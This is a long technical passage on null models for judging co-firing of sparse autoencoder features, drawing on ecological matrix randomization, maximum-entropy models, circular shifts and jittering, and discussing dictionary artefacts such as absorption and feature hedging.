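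A program that counts only successful swaps generally favours tables with many checkerboards. Strona, Nappo and colleagues (2014), in *A fast and unbiased procedure to randomize ecological binary matrices*, use an example with three rows and three columns, in which both the row totals and the column totals are 1, 2 and 1. Only five tables fit these totals. One allows four different swaps and the other four allow three each, so the program spends 4/16, or 25%, of its steps at the first table and 18.75% at each of the others, instead of 20% at each. Fixing the number of attempts in advance, so that a failed attempt counts as a step spent at the same table, removes the bias.

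Most swap attempts on a sparse table fail. In a random table where a share f of the cells are ones, the chance of finding a checkerboard is about 2f²(1 − f)². The chance is one in eight for a half-full table and about one in 60 for a table that is 10% full, which agrees with what Strona and colleagues measured. With 60 active features out of 16,384, it falls to about one in 37,600.

A better version for firing tables picks two firings at random instead of two rows and two columns. Most pairs of firings in a sparse table can be swapped, so most attempts succeed. But each swap moves only two firings, and a table with a million tokens and 60 firings per token has 60 million. *Diatom Cooccurrence Shows Less Segregation than Predicted from Niche Modeling*, an ecological study, found that making twice as many swaps as there were 1s in the table was too few, because some random tables still resembled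 the previous ones. It used ten times as many swaps as 1s, which here would be 600 million swaps for each random table.

### Curveball

Strona and colleagues proposed a method that moves many firings at once. They compare it to children trading baseball cards, where no child wants two copies of the same card. For a firing table, the features are the children and the tokens are the cards:

1. List the tokens on which each feature fires.
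2. Pick two features at random.
3. Set aside the tokens that are on both lists, which stay where they are.
4. Pool the tokens that are on only one of the lists.
5. Deal the pool back at random, giving each feature as many tokens as it put in.
6. Repeat with another two features.

In the ten-token text, the "money" feature fires on the first "bank", "raised" and "rates", and the "water" feature fires on "river", the second "bank" and "flooded". The two features share no tokens, so all six go into the pool, and there are 20 ways to assign three to each feature. One trade can replace all of a feature's firings, while a swap replaces only one. Each token in the pool still has exactly one of the two features firing on it, so the token totals don't change.

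Strona and colleagues checked that the method samples all tables equally often, using a small example with five possible tables. They generated 10,000 random tables from each of the five, and all five appeared about equally often. A formal proof followed a year later. *A unifying framework for fast randomization of ecological networks* (Carstens, Berger and Strona, 2016) uses the same three-part argument for several extensions of the method.

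First, trades must be able to lead from any allowed table to any other. They can, because every swap is also a trade in which each side gives up one item, and swaps alone are enough to connect all the tables. Second, the process must not get stuck in a regular alternation between two groups of tables. It doesn't, because a deal sometimes returns every item to its previous owner and leaves the table unchanged. Third, a trade from one table to another must be exactly as likely as the reverse trade. With r features in the table, and s_A and s_B items put into the pool by A and B, the probability of any particular new arrangement is

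2 / (r(r − 1)) × s_A! × s_B! / (s_A + s_B)!

For "money" and "water", the probability is 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/200, where 1/10 is the chance of picking those two features and 1/20 is the chance of that particular deal. The trade leaves the sizes of both contributions unchanged, so the reverse trade also has a probability of 1/200.

The third condition makes the result uniform. If all tables are equally likely at some point, then the flow between any two tables is the same in both directions, so all tables stay equally likely. The first two conditions guarantee that the process approaches this uniform distribution from any starting table.

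### How many trades are enough?

The proof applies only in the long run, and the number of steps needed, called the mixing time, is much less certain. Carstens and Kleer proved that Curveball mixes rapidly whenever swapping does, where "rapidly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. Earlier work had proved that swapping mixes rapidly when all the column totals are equal, as they are for dictionaries with exactly k features per token. But these guarantees are too loose to use. For networks in which each of n nodes has d links, one proven bound grows as d²⁴ × n⁹ × log n.

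In practice, researchers use experiments to decide how many swaps or trades to run. Strona and colleagues shuffled a half-full 100-by-100 table until the number of cells that differed from the original leveled off. This took about 50,000 attempted swaps but fewer than 200 trades. Each trade takes more computation than a swap, so trades were only about twenty times faster overall. On a cheap laptop, a half-full 10,000-by-10,000 table took less than 10 seconds with Curveball trades and almost 30 minutes with swaps.

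Neal (2023), in *Mixing time for uniform sampling of bipartite graphs with fixed degrees*, objects to this way of judging when to stop. The shuffle should draw every allowed table with equal probability, including those very similar to the original, so it should not aim for a table as different as possible. Neal instead generated 500 tables at a time and tested whether the distribution of their distances from the original had stopped changing. He found that tables needed at least ten trades per row, rather than the usual five, and more if they were fuller or had many more columns than rows. He also recommends trading along the shorter side of the table, which here means between features.

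For 16,384 features, ten trades per row is about 164,000 trades. Each feature takes part in about 20 of them, so the program handles each of the 60 million firings about 20 times, or 1.2 billion list entries in all. Godard and Neal's (2021) *fastball* implementation avoids sorting the lists after each trade, which made trades about four times faster with a million columns. At ten nanoseconds per entry, a random table would take about 12 seconds.

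| Method | Work for one random table with 60 million firings |
|---|---|
| Swaps between random cells | more than 22 trillion attempts |
| Swaps between random firings | roughly 600 million attempts |
| Curveball | at least 164,000 trades, handling 1.2 billion list entries |

The Curveball figure is the least secure of the three. Neal's largest tables had 200 rows and 200 columns. A formula he fitted to them would give about 19 million trades for this firing table, over a hundred times the minimum, although he calls the formula "almost certainly overfitted". Carstens, Hamann and colleagues (2018) report more encouraging evidence in *Parallel and I/O-efficient Randomisation of Massive Networks using Global Curveball Trades*. In each round, they paired up all the nodes of a network and made every pair trade. Twenty rounds randomised their networks at least as well as ten swaps per link. For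 16,384 features, twenty rounds is again about 164,000 trades. However, their networks had only one kind of node, and they measured mixing only on small networks. It would be sensible to double the number of trades and check that the expected overlaps stay the same.

A single random table is of little use. *Backbone*, which describes software for finding significant links in such tables, notes that there is no known formula for the distribution of a pair's overlap when both sets of totals are fixed, so it has to be simulated. Godard and Neal calculate that they need 164,710 random tables to test, at the 5% level, which pairs of US senators sponsored unusually many or few of the same bills. That took 11 minutes for 102 senators and 5,086 bills. Generating that many random versions of the firing table, at 12 seconds each, would take 23 days, before any correction for testing 134 million pairs.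 Counting the overlaps in each random table takes more work than the shuffling, since with 20 or 100 features per token there are about 2.6 billion instances of two features sharing a token. Shuffling is therefore a good way to estimate expected overlaps or compare a few summary statistics, but a poor way to get a separate p-value for every pair.

### Keeping the totals on average

A maximum-entropy model avoids shuffling by letting the totals vary a little from one random table to the next, while keeping their averages equal to the real totals. In ecology, one practical reason to let totals vary is that if chance assembled a community a second time, the numbers of species and sites would not be exactly the same (Ulrich and Gotelli, 2012). Ulrich and Gotelli vary the totals with a four-step random procedure, whereas a maximum-entropy model has a formula.

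Entropy here measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible tables. Of all the ways to assign probabilities that give the right average totals, the model takes the most even one, which adds no further assumptions. In that model every cell is independent, and feature i fires on token t with probability

p(i, t) = x_i × y_t / (1 + x_i × y_t)

Each feature has a multiplier x and each token has a multiplier y. A program finds them by adjusting the x's until each feature's expected firing count matches the data, then the y's until each token's expected total does, and repeating until both match at once. Tokens with the same total share a multiplier, so the example where every token has a total of 20 or 100 needs only two y's for its million tokens.

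When the probabilities are small, the denominator is close to 1 and the maximum-entropy formula gives nearly the same result as the earlier product of row and column totals. The two differ for common features on tokens with many active features, where the product, unlike the maximum-entropy formula, can exceed 1. In EcoSim's finch data, for example, the most common species lives on 17 islands, Hispaniola has seven species, and the table has 55 occurrences, so the product formula gives a "probability" of 17 × 7 / 55 = 2.16.

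The expected overlap of A and B is the sum of p(A, t) × p(B, t) over all tokens. For rare features, the overlap approximately follows a Poisson distribution with that mean, which gives a p-value. With the token totals from the example, Pair 2 has an expected overlap of about 0.0144, and the probability of five or more shared tokens is about 5 × 10⁻¹². That is roughly seven times the p-value from Fisher's test, but still well below the Bonferroni threshold. If the token totals take a hundred different values, computing the expected overlap for all 134 million pairs requires about 13 billion multiplications, less than the work of a few dozen shuffles.

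This model is somewhat less sensitive for common features, because it lets their firing counts vary too. Suppose two features each fire on half of a million tokens and all token totals are equal. The expected overlap is 250,000 whether or not the firing counts are fixed, but its standard deviation is 250 if they are fixed and 433 if they are not. For features that fire on a few percent of tokens or less, the difference is negligible. The model also does not account for features competing to be active in a dictionary with exactly k active features per token, so it gives an expected lift of 1 there instead of 1 − 1/k.

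For a large dictionary, maximum entropy seems the better default, with a few dozen Curveball shuffles as a check on its expected overlaps.

### When the totals contain the signal

Keeping the token totals is a mistake if the relation under study is the reason some tokens have many active features. Suppose a dictionary has 80 features that all fire on the same half of the tokens and nowhere else. Every token also has 20 active features from the rest of the dictionary, which fire independently of each other and of the 80. The token totals are again 20 and 100.

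Any two of the 80 features have a lift of 2 against a null model that keeps only firing counts. If the null model also keeps token totals, the product formula gives an expected lift of 1.44, and the observed lift falls to 2 / 1.44 = 1.38. This removes more than half of the excess over 1, even though the association is as strong as it could be. Any two features from the rest of the dictionary are independent and have a lift of 1 against their firing counts, but against the stricter null model their lift is 1 / 1.44 = 0.69, so they appear to fire together less often than chance. Both distortions arise because the null model makes every feature fire more on busy tokens, when only the 80 do.

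This is another form of the Narcissus effect, and its size depends on how much of the token totals the group accounts for. A family of three features can add at most three to a total of 60, so keeping the totals hides almost none of its co-firing. A block of 80 features can account for much more of the total, so keeping the totals can hide much more of its co-firing. The totals should also be computed over the whole dictionary. In the ten-token example, which has only five features, "inside a sentence" largely determined which tokens had any firings, so the strictest null model could not test its effect.

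A researcher who already suspects a particular group can leave it out when counting the token totals. In the example, every token then has a total of 20, the factor is 1, and the lifts return to 2 for the group and 1 for the other features. This doesn't help in a search for unknown groups. A null model with fixed token totals also can't be used to test whether features in general fire together more than chance predicts, because the totals already determine how many instances of co-firing the table contains.

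Simulated data won't settle which null model to use. *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models* criticises one of Ulrich and Gotelli's comparisons for favouring whichever shuffle most resembles the procedure that generated the test data. Keeping the token totals would look unnecessary if every feature in a simulated firing table fired at a constant rate, and essential if some tokens had many more active features than others. Running both null models on the real table is more informative. Where their results differ for a pair, the researcher can read the tokens with the most active features among those on which both fire, and see whether the two have anything in common besides firing alongside many other features.

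## Documents, topics and the unit of counting

The shuffles described so far can move a firing from a Python script to a soup recipe. But a cooking feature may fire dozens of times in one document and then not at all in the next thousand. Shuffling across the whole text therefore breaks up each feature's own firing pattern as well as its relation to other features.

### Firings follow documents

When a feature fires, the model's activations point further than usual in that feature's direction. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured how much of that increase remained some tokens later, using ordinary SAEs for two small language models. In natural documents, each doubling of the distance removed about a fifth of the remaining increase, and some was still left after 512 tokens. They also built artificial texts by joining sentences from different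 documents. In these texts, each doubling removed nearly half, and the increase disappeared well before 512 tokens. Individual sentences were intact in both kinds of text, so the difference must come from documents staying on one subject.

This experiment measured the direction of the activations, which can point partly towards a feature without making it fire. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Beyond Token Scale*. They took a passage and searched 749 candidates of equal length for another from the same document, using only the similarity of the passages' features. The two passages shared few words. With the best token-by-token SAE, the right passage was among the top five 64.1% of the time, compared with 0.7% by chance.

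Position within a document also affects co-activation. Features for titles, greetings or import statements fire mostly near the start, so any two of them would look related when compared with a shuffle that ignores position.

### Two features that fire only in code

Suppose a text has a million tokens, and a tenth of them are program code. Features A and B fire only on code tokens, each on 1% of them, independently of each other.

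| | Tokens | A fires | B fires | Both fire | Expected | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Other text | 900,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| All text | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The two features are unrelated within code, but their lift over the whole text is 10. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁷, and with ten million tokens the p-value would be far below the Bonferroni threshold for 134 million pairs. Preserving the number of active features per token doesn't help either, because code tokens may have as many active features as other tokens.

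For features confined to one topic, the lift is 1 divided by the topic's share of the text. If a dictionary has 1,000 such features for code, they form 499,500 pairs with a lift of 10, and a clustering program would probably report one enormous family. When features also fire elsewhere, the lift is

lift = average of (a × b) / (average of a × average of b)

where a and b are the two firing rates within each topic, and the averages weight each topic by its share of the text. If A and B fire on 1% of code tokens and 0.1% of other tokens, the lift falls to 3.0. If A keeps those rates but B fires on 0.1% of code tokens and 1% of the rest, the lift is 0.58, and the features seem to avoid each other.

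Whether the lift of 10 is an artefact depends on the claim it is used to support. It is good evidence that both features relate to code, and a null model that held the topic fixed would discard that evidence. The lift does not support more specific claims, such as that both features respond to loops or that one helps to cause the other, because those require a lift above 1 within code.

Controlling for a broad topic such as code might not be enough. Suppose half of the code is Python and both features fire only there. If they are independent within Python, their lift within code is still 2. But a researcher could keep narrowing the topic until it contained little except the tokens on which A fires, and the test could then detect no relation, just as ecologists can condition away the competition they are looking for. The claim being tested should therefore determine the topic. For example,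 someone who claims that two features share a role in Python syntax should compare them within Python.

### Counting in larger units

Related features often fire on different tokens. In "The bank raised rates", the "money" feature fires on "rates" but the feature for the word "bank" doesn't. Many researchers therefore count two features as co-firing if both fire in the same sentence, paragraph or document. Larger units produce more overlap by chance.

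If a feature with firing rate r fires independently on every token, the probability that it appears at least once in a block of L tokens is

1 − (1 − r)^L

If a feature fires independently on each token with probability 0.1%, the probability that it fires at least once in a block of 256 tokens is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶ = 0.226. Li and colleagues used blocks of this size in 2024 to look for groups of SAE features. Two unrelated features of this kind would both fire in 0.226², or about 5%, of blocks. In a million tokens, they would both fire in about 200 blocks but on only about one token.

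| Unit | Tokens | Units with the feature | Units shared by chance | Highest possible lift | Jaccard by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1,000 | 0.0005 |
| Sentence | 25 | 2.5% | 0.06% | 40 | 0.013 |
| Paragraph | 100 | 9.5% | 0.9% | 10.5 | 0.050 |
| Block | 256 | 22.6% | 5.1% | 4.4 | 0.13 |
| Document | 1,000 | 63% | 40% | 1.6 | 0.46 |

When the unit is a document, unrelated features reach a Jaccard score of 0.46, which would suggest a close relation between two rare features if the unit were a token. Thresholds for lift also don't transfer between units, since no pair in the table can reach a lift of 5 at the block level.

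These figures assume that firings are spread out, but real firings often cluster. Suppose each feature's 1,000 firings come in 100 runs of ten, and each run falls in a separate block. The feature then appears in 100 of the 3,906 blocks, and two unrelated features share about 2.6 blocks instead of 200. A researcher who calculated the expected overlap from token firing rates would wrongly conclude that the two features co-occur much less often than chance predicts. The expected count should come from the number of blocks in which each feature appears.

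*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) compares sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters as units of counting on the same data. Winnicki et al. ran a model on a biology textbook and kept SAE features that seemed to represent biological concepts. They counted a feature as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there passed that feature's threshold, and as present in a larger unit if it was present in any sentence of that unit. They linked features with high Jaccard scores and checked how well the links matched the book's chapters.

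| Unit of counting | Match with chapters | Match with subchapters | Link weight within one chapter | Distance within chapters / between chapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 2.005 | 0.849 | 87.0% | 0.828 |
| Paragraph | 2.190 | 0.836 | 81.1% | 0.781 |
| Subchapter | 1.109 | 0.226 | 57.5% | 0.849 |
| Chapter | 0.995 | 0.247 | 23.0% | 0.983 |

The match is a scaled measure of shared information that can exceed 1. Counting by chapter gave the worst match with chapters because firing in one sentence is enough to mark a feature as present in a whole chapter, and because a book has so few chapters that many features end up with nearly the same row of zeros and ones. Counting by sentence or paragraph preserves where in the chapter a feature fires, and how often.

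The feature selection already favoured features concentrated in particular parts of the book, which gave all four graphs an advantage. This matters less for comparing the units, because the four graphs use the same features. A more important limitation is that shared topics alone could produce the 87%. Two features that fire throughout the chapter on breathing will share some of its sentences even if nothing else connects them. The graph is therefore good evidence that features follow the book's topics, but it can't establish closer relations between them within a chapter.

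### Shuffles that stay within a document or topic

One remedy is to sort the tokens into groups and let B's firings move only within their own group. If N(g) is the number of tokens in group g, and n_A(g) and n_B(g) are the firing counts there, the expected overlap is

Σ n_A(g) × n_B(g) / N(g)

With code as one group and all other text as another, the expected overlap of the two code features is 10, the same as observed.

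Documents are the easiest groups to use because they need no labels. Shuffling within them accounts for subject, language, author and format, but not for changes within a document. Suppose a 1,000-token news article has a 100-token paragraph about an election, and two features fire independently, each on ten tokens of that paragraph. They will share one token on average. A shuffle within the article predicts only 0.1, which again gives a misleading lift of 10, this time within a single document.

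Grouping documents by topic requires labels, and some collections, such as the Pile, supply rough ones. The Pile is a large training corpus assembled from 22 sources, including academic papers, books and code. A researcher could also sort documents automatically, but shouldn't use the features being tested to do so, because a group of co-firing features could then define its own topic and go undetected.

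A third option is to group all occurrences of the same token, so that a firing on "bank" can move only to another "bank". In the ten-token example, the feature for the word "bank" fires on both occurrences of the word, and the "money" feature fires on one of them. The two features share one token wherever the shuffle puts that firing, so their lift falls from 1.67 to 1, which means their overlap is no greater than the word itself would produce.

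This null model would be useful for a link that Winnicki and colleagues found between a feature for "yellow" and one for national parks. Most sentences with both features were about Yellowstone. If the "yellow" feature fires on the park's name, its firings would stay on that name in every shuffled text, and the link should no longer stand out. But a token that occurs only once can't exchange firings, so grouping by both document and token would leave most firings where they are.

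### Circular shifts

Shuffling within groups still breaks up a feature's runs. Neuroscientists encounter this problem in recordings where brain activity drifts slowly. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical study in which the brain activity of mice appeared to follow the price of a cryptocurrency. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* reports that independent simulations of the same predator–prey cycle are also often correlated.

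A common solution is the circular shift. For features, a program would move all of B's firings in a document forward by the same number of tokens, chosen at random for each document, and any that ran off the end would reappear at the beginning. B keeps its runs and the gaps between them but loses its alignment with A. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* applies such a test to data from monkeys, with a separate random shift for each recording session and 10,000 repetitions.

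Circular shifts give the same expected overlap as an ordinary shuffle within the document. In a document of L tokens, each firing of B lands on a given firing of A in exactly one of the L possible shifts, so the average overlap is n_A × n_B / L. The two methods differ in how widely the overlap varies around that average.

Suppose A and B each fire on ten consecutive tokens of a 1,000-token document, and the two runs overlap by five tokens. If a shuffle scatters B's firings, the probability of an overlap of five or more is about one in 130 million. With circular shifts, 11 of the 1,000 positions give an overlap that large, so the p-value is 0.011. The average overlap is 0.1 under both null models, so lift alone can't distinguish them. Yet the result looks overwhelming under the shuffle, while under circular shifts it is unremarkable in a search through millions of pairs.

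A circular shift joins the end of a signal to its beginning, so a slow drift over a session creates a jump that the real data don't contain (*Tablet-Camera Iris Landmarks and EEG/PPG-Derived Arousal Indices During Naturalistic Reading*). In the simulations of *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, several methods, including circular shifts, gave false positive rates of up to 100% on slowly drifting signals. Two features that fire only in the opening lines of documents would pose a similar problem, because a shift usually moves one feature's activations away from the opening. But *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* warns that circular shifts can also be too conservative when slow changes are part of what the researcher wants to detect.

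Another approach is to combine recordings made on different occasions. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* recommends randomly pairing brain responses with speech from other trials, but notes that ten trials allow at most 100 pairings. Text is much easier to obtain. A researcher could compare A's firings in one document with B's in another of the same topic and length, aligned at the first token. This keeps the runs and the effects of position, but removes anything the two features share because of a document's particular subject.

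### Jittering and the problem of merged firings

Neuroscientists also shift spikes, the brief electrical pulses of neurons, by small random amounts to separate fast coincidences from slow ones. This is called jittering or dithering. The method in *A novel, jitter-based method for detecting and measuring spike synchrony* moves each spike by a random amount up to a chosen limit, which destroys precise coincidences but keeps slower changes in how often each neuron fires. In a variant described in *Analysis of spiking synchrony in visual cortex*, spikes move only within fixed 20-millisecond windows, so the count in every window stays the same.

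The variant is easy to apply to text by shuffling firings within windows of, say, 20 tokens. Repeating this with windows of 1,000, 100 and 20 tokens would show the distance over which two features are related. For the features in the election paragraph, the lift would fall from 10 to 1 once the windows were small enough to fit within the paragraph. Very small windows leave little to test because they allow few rearrangements, and a one-token window allows none.

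Jittering can produce many false positives when combined with larger units of counting. *Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations* (Stella, Bouss et al., 2022) compared six methods on artificial neurons that fired independently, so any significant pattern was a false positive. Time was divided into 5-millisecond bins, and only whether a neuron fired in each bin was recorded, just as a researcher might record only whether a feature fires in each sentence. The standard method, which moves each spike separately by up to 25 milliseconds, gave 522 false positives with one model of neural firing and 302 with another. The other five methods gave around 14 with the first model and 9 with the second, except for one that gave 52 with the second.

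The cause was that jittering merged spikes. Real neurons pause after firing, so two spikes from the same neuron rarely fall in the same bin. Jittering moved some spikes into the same bin, where they were counted as one, and some neurons lost up to 10% of their spikes. This made patterns seem less likely to occur by chance than they were. In recordings from two monkeys, the standard method gave 203 and 121 significant patterns, while shifting all of a neuron's spikes in a trial by the same amount gave 7 and 14.

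For features, the error would usually be in the opposite direction. If a feature fires ten times in one sentence of a 40-sentence document, shuffling those firings across the document spreads them over about nine sentences. The shuffled text then has too much overlap between features, so real relations may go unnoticed. The simplest fix is to first record which sentences contain each feature, then shuffle or shift those records.

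### Passages from the same document

Wang and colleagues compared passages from the same document with passages from different documents. They had trained SAEs on the model's activations, averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. One version, Cross-Chunk, learned to predict the average for the neighbouring chunk instead of reproducing its input.

The test used 2,048 pairs of adjacent chunks and a sample of 8,192 features from each dictionary of 65,536, excluding features with a support below eight. Each feature's score was how often it fired in both chunks of a pair, minus how often it did so in pairs of the same lengths drawn from different documents. Matching the lengths matters because a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens has a 3% chance of firing at least once in 32 tokens and a 40% chance in 512. The model processed each chunk separately, so a feature couldn't fire in the second chunk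 merely because the first was in the model's context.

Cross-Chunk features persisted the most. They were also used more evenly, scoring 32.5% on a measure that reaches 100% when all features in use have equal total activation. That was more than five times the score of an ordinary token-level SAE.

The ranking is hard to interpret, partly because Cross-Chunk's training rewards features that help to predict neighbouring text. The score, which the paper calls persistence lift, also subtracts the rate expected by chance instead of dividing by it, so common features dominate the average. A feature that fires in 30% of chunks, and in 60% of the chunks next to those, scores 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09. One that fires in 1% of chunks, and also in 60% of the chunks next to those, scores only 0.0059, although its ratio to chance is 60 instead of 2. Token-level features also have an advantage in raw frequency,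 because they count as present if they fire on any token of a chunk.

The design could be more useful for pairs of features. A researcher could measure how often A and B fire in the same chunk and how often A fires in one chunk and B in the next, then divide each rate by the rate for chunks from different documents. If every document were either all code or all prose, both ratios would be about 10 for the two code features, and this match would suggest that they share only a topic. A pair with a closer relation should have a higher ratio within a chunk than between neighbouring chunks.

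### How much a million tokens are worth

A text also provides less evidence when features fire in runs. Pair 2 shares five tokens, and its p-value of about 7 × 10⁻¹³ was calculated as if every firing were a separate event. Suppose that each feature's 100 firings come in ten runs of ten tokens. There are 100 ways to pair a run of A with a run of B, and each pair has an 11 in a million chance of overlapping by at least five tokens, so the p-value is about 0.001. The expected overlap is still 0.01 and the lift is still 500, but all five shared tokens may come from one chance overlap between two runs.

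The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of independent tokens:

effective N = N / (1 + 2 × Σ r_A(k) × r_B(k))

Here r_A(k) is the correlation between A's firing on one token and its firing k tokens later, and the sum runs over all distances k. For runs of ten tokens, the correlation is 0.9 at a distance of one token, 0.8 at two, and so on down to zero. If both features fire in such runs, the sum is 2.85 and the divisor is 6.7, so a million tokens are equivalent to about 149,000 independent tokens. If B's firings are isolated, r_B(k) is zero, so the divisor is 1 and the effective number of tokens is still a million, however long A's runs are.

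For pair 1, whose features share 6,000 tokens, runs like these would reduce G² from 222 to about 33, which is still well above 3.84 but below the Bonferroni threshold for 134 million pairs. For rare features such as those in pair 2, the overlap is usually zero and occasionally several tokens at once, so counting the possible overlaps of runs, or using circular shifts, is more reliable than adjusting N.

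The divisor could be much larger for features that fade slowly. If firings stayed correlated as long as the activations Luo and colleagues measured in natural documents, starting from a perfect correlation at one token, the divisor would be about 50 over 512 tokens. With the faster decay in their mixed texts, it would be about 5. Both figures are probably too high, since a feature can stop firing while the activations still point partly in its direction.

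A simple precaution is to count how many different documents contain the overlap. Five shared tokens in five unrelated documents are much better evidence than five in one document, or in five copies of the same software licence. To put a margin of error on lift, a researcher can repeatedly draw whole documents at random with replacement and recalculate the lift. This keeps each document's runs and topics intact, but copies of the same text should be removed first.

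## Co-firing that comes from the dictionary itself

All the null models so far start from a firing table, which records when the dictionary's features fire. This can differ from when the model represents the properties those features stand for. An SAE can make two unrelated features fire together, or prevent two closely related ones from doing so. Shuffling the table can't reveal these errors, because they are already in the data being shuffled.

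### Thresholds and batches

The directions in a large dictionary overlap, so a strong signal for feature A can slightly raise feature B's score. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) call this incoming cross-talk. They show that an SAE can offset the average cross-talk by adding a constant to B's score, but the same constant can't cancel it on every token.

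Suppose features A and B detect unrelated properties that each occur on 10,000 of a million tokens and share 100, as chance predicts. Suppose also that cross-talk makes B fire weakly on a tenth of the other 9,900 tokens with A. B now fires on 10,990 tokens and shares 1,090 with A, where chance predicts about 110, so the lift is 9.9. Raising B's threshold above these weak activations brings the lift back to 1. Lift is therefore worth calculating at several thresholds, although a higher threshold can also remove genuine weak activations.

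In BatchTopK dictionaries, the cutoff also depends on the other tokens in the batch. For example, an SAE might keep the four highest scores in a batch of two tokens. The first token's features score 9, 6, 4 and 3. If the second token's features score 8, 2, 1 and 1, the SAE keeps 9, 8, 6 and 4, so three features fire on the first token. If the second token's features score 10, 7, 5 and 5, the SAE keeps 10, 9, 7 and 6, so only two features fire on the first token. The features that scored 6 and 4 therefore fire together in one batch but not in the other, even though the first token's scores are the same in both.

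The fixed thresholds in *MetaSAEs* remove this dependence. They preserve how often each feature fires, but not necessarily which tokens it fires on. The difference should be small if the batches were large and well mixed, because the cutoff then hardly varies.

### When a general feature falls silent

In absorption, a general feature stops firing wherever a more specific one fires. To see why training favours this, suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" by orthogonal unit vectors d₁ and d₂. Every dog is an animal, so the activation is d₁ + d₂ on tokens about dogs and d₁ on tokens about other animals.

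A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs two activations of 1 on a dog token, which add up to 2. If the "dog" feature instead uses the decoder direction (d₁ + d₂) / √2, it reproduces the whole activation vector alone, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so a penalty on the sum of activations favours the second solution.

The "animal" feature now has to stay silent on dogs. An encoder direction of d₁ − d₂ achieves this, because it gives a score of 1 on other animals and 1 − 1 = 0 on dogs. If a million tokens include 50,000 about animals, of which 10,000 are about dogs, the counts are:

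| | "Animal" | "Dog" | Both | Expected | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties in the model | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 20 |
| Features in the dictionary | 40,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

Two features with the closest possible positive relation now never fire together. We would expect 400 shared tokens by chance but observe none, so any of the earlier tests would overwhelmingly reject chance, and the researcher would draw the wrong conclusion.

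This solution needs an encoder that differs from the decoder. In a tied SAE, which uses the same direction for both, a "dog" feature along (d₁ + d₂) / √2 would also fire on other animals. Tied SAEs therefore avoid absorption in examples this simple.

Independent properties can look mutually exclusive if the dictionary has more features than it needs to represent them separately. Suppose two properties each occur on 20% of tokens and occur together on 4%. An SAE with an extra feature may use it for the combination and turn off the two separate features on those tokens. The separate features then each fire on 16% of tokens and never fire together, although they would fire together on about 2.6% of tokens if they were independent.

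Too few features cause a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that an SAE with fewer features than the model merges parts of correlated features, and that the merging gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. They consider it almost certain that language models have correlated features and that SAEs trained on them have fewer features than the model.

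Hedging can create co-firing between mutually exclusive features. Suppose the SAE has features for dogs and cats but none for animals in general, and both features include part of the "animal" direction. Both may then fire weakly on other animals. Suppose that, in a sample of one million tokens, dogs and cats each occur on 10,000 tokens, never together, and other animals occur on 30,000. If both features fire on all 30,000 of those, each fires on 40,000 tokens in total. We would expect them to share 1,600 tokens by chance, so the lift is about 19. If the threshold is raised above the weak activations, each feature fires only on its own 10,000 tokens and the lift falls to zero.

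### Two features for one direction

Many of the dense features that Sun and colleagues studied come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. Each pair represents a single line in the model's activations, with one feature for the positive side and one for the negative. They multiplied the cosine similarity of two features' encoder directions by that of their decoder directions, and scored each feature by its highest product with any other feature. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern appeared in two types of SAE and in GPT-2 and Gemma models.

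If the encoder directions are exactly opposite, one feature's score rises as the other's falls, and with positive thresholds both can't fire on the same token. Suppose each fires on 40% of a million tokens. If they fired independently, they would share about 160,000 tokens, but they share none. Phi is −0.67, the lowest value these firing rates allow. The overlap would be zero on any dataset, so the negative correlation reflects only the encoder directions and thresholds.

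Reading the tokens where the features fire may not reveal this. One pair of features seemed to follow facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, but healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues then steered the model towards one feature or the other, and a language model judged which feature's examples the new text resembled. For this pair, the judge was unsure in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 71% when they came from elsewhere. The two features may therefore mark whichever topics are competing in the current text. Comparing the encoder directions of pairs that rarely fire together would identify such cases before anyone interprets them as two mutually exclusive concepts.

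### Training an SAE to reduce co-firing

A change in training can alter co-firing even when the model and text stay the same. The *MetaSAEs* experiment trained an SAE with 20,480 features on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, alongside a second SAE with 1,800 features. The second SAE tried to rebuild each decoder direction of the first from a few shared parts. For each direction, the first SAE paid a penalty of

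exp(−error² / σ²)

where error is the distance between the direction and its rebuilt version, and σ sets how quickly the penalty fades. The penalty is close to 1 for a direction that is easy to rebuild. It is meant to discourage features that blend several concepts, such as an "Einstein" feature that earlier work had broken down into "scientist", "German" and "famous person".

At the best of nine settings, the jointly trained SAE had a mean absolute phi of about 0.0021 over about 209 million feature pairs, 7.5% below the baseline SAE's 0.00227. The paper reports a p-value far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but its test treats the pairs as independent, although each feature belongs to 20,479 of them. Comparing whole training runs is more informative. Four other ordinary SAEs averaged 0.00215, with a spread of only about 0.00001, so most of the 7.5% reflects an unusually high baseline. The jointly trained SAE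 is only about 2% below that average, and the author chose its settings largely by this same measure.

Training both SAEs together without the penalty had no systematic effect, so the joint set-up alone doesn't explain the fall. Better reconstruction can't be the cause either, because the reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. The strongest penalty raised mean absolute phi by 2.6% to 3.8%, which contradicts the paper's claim that the effect grows steadily with the penalty.

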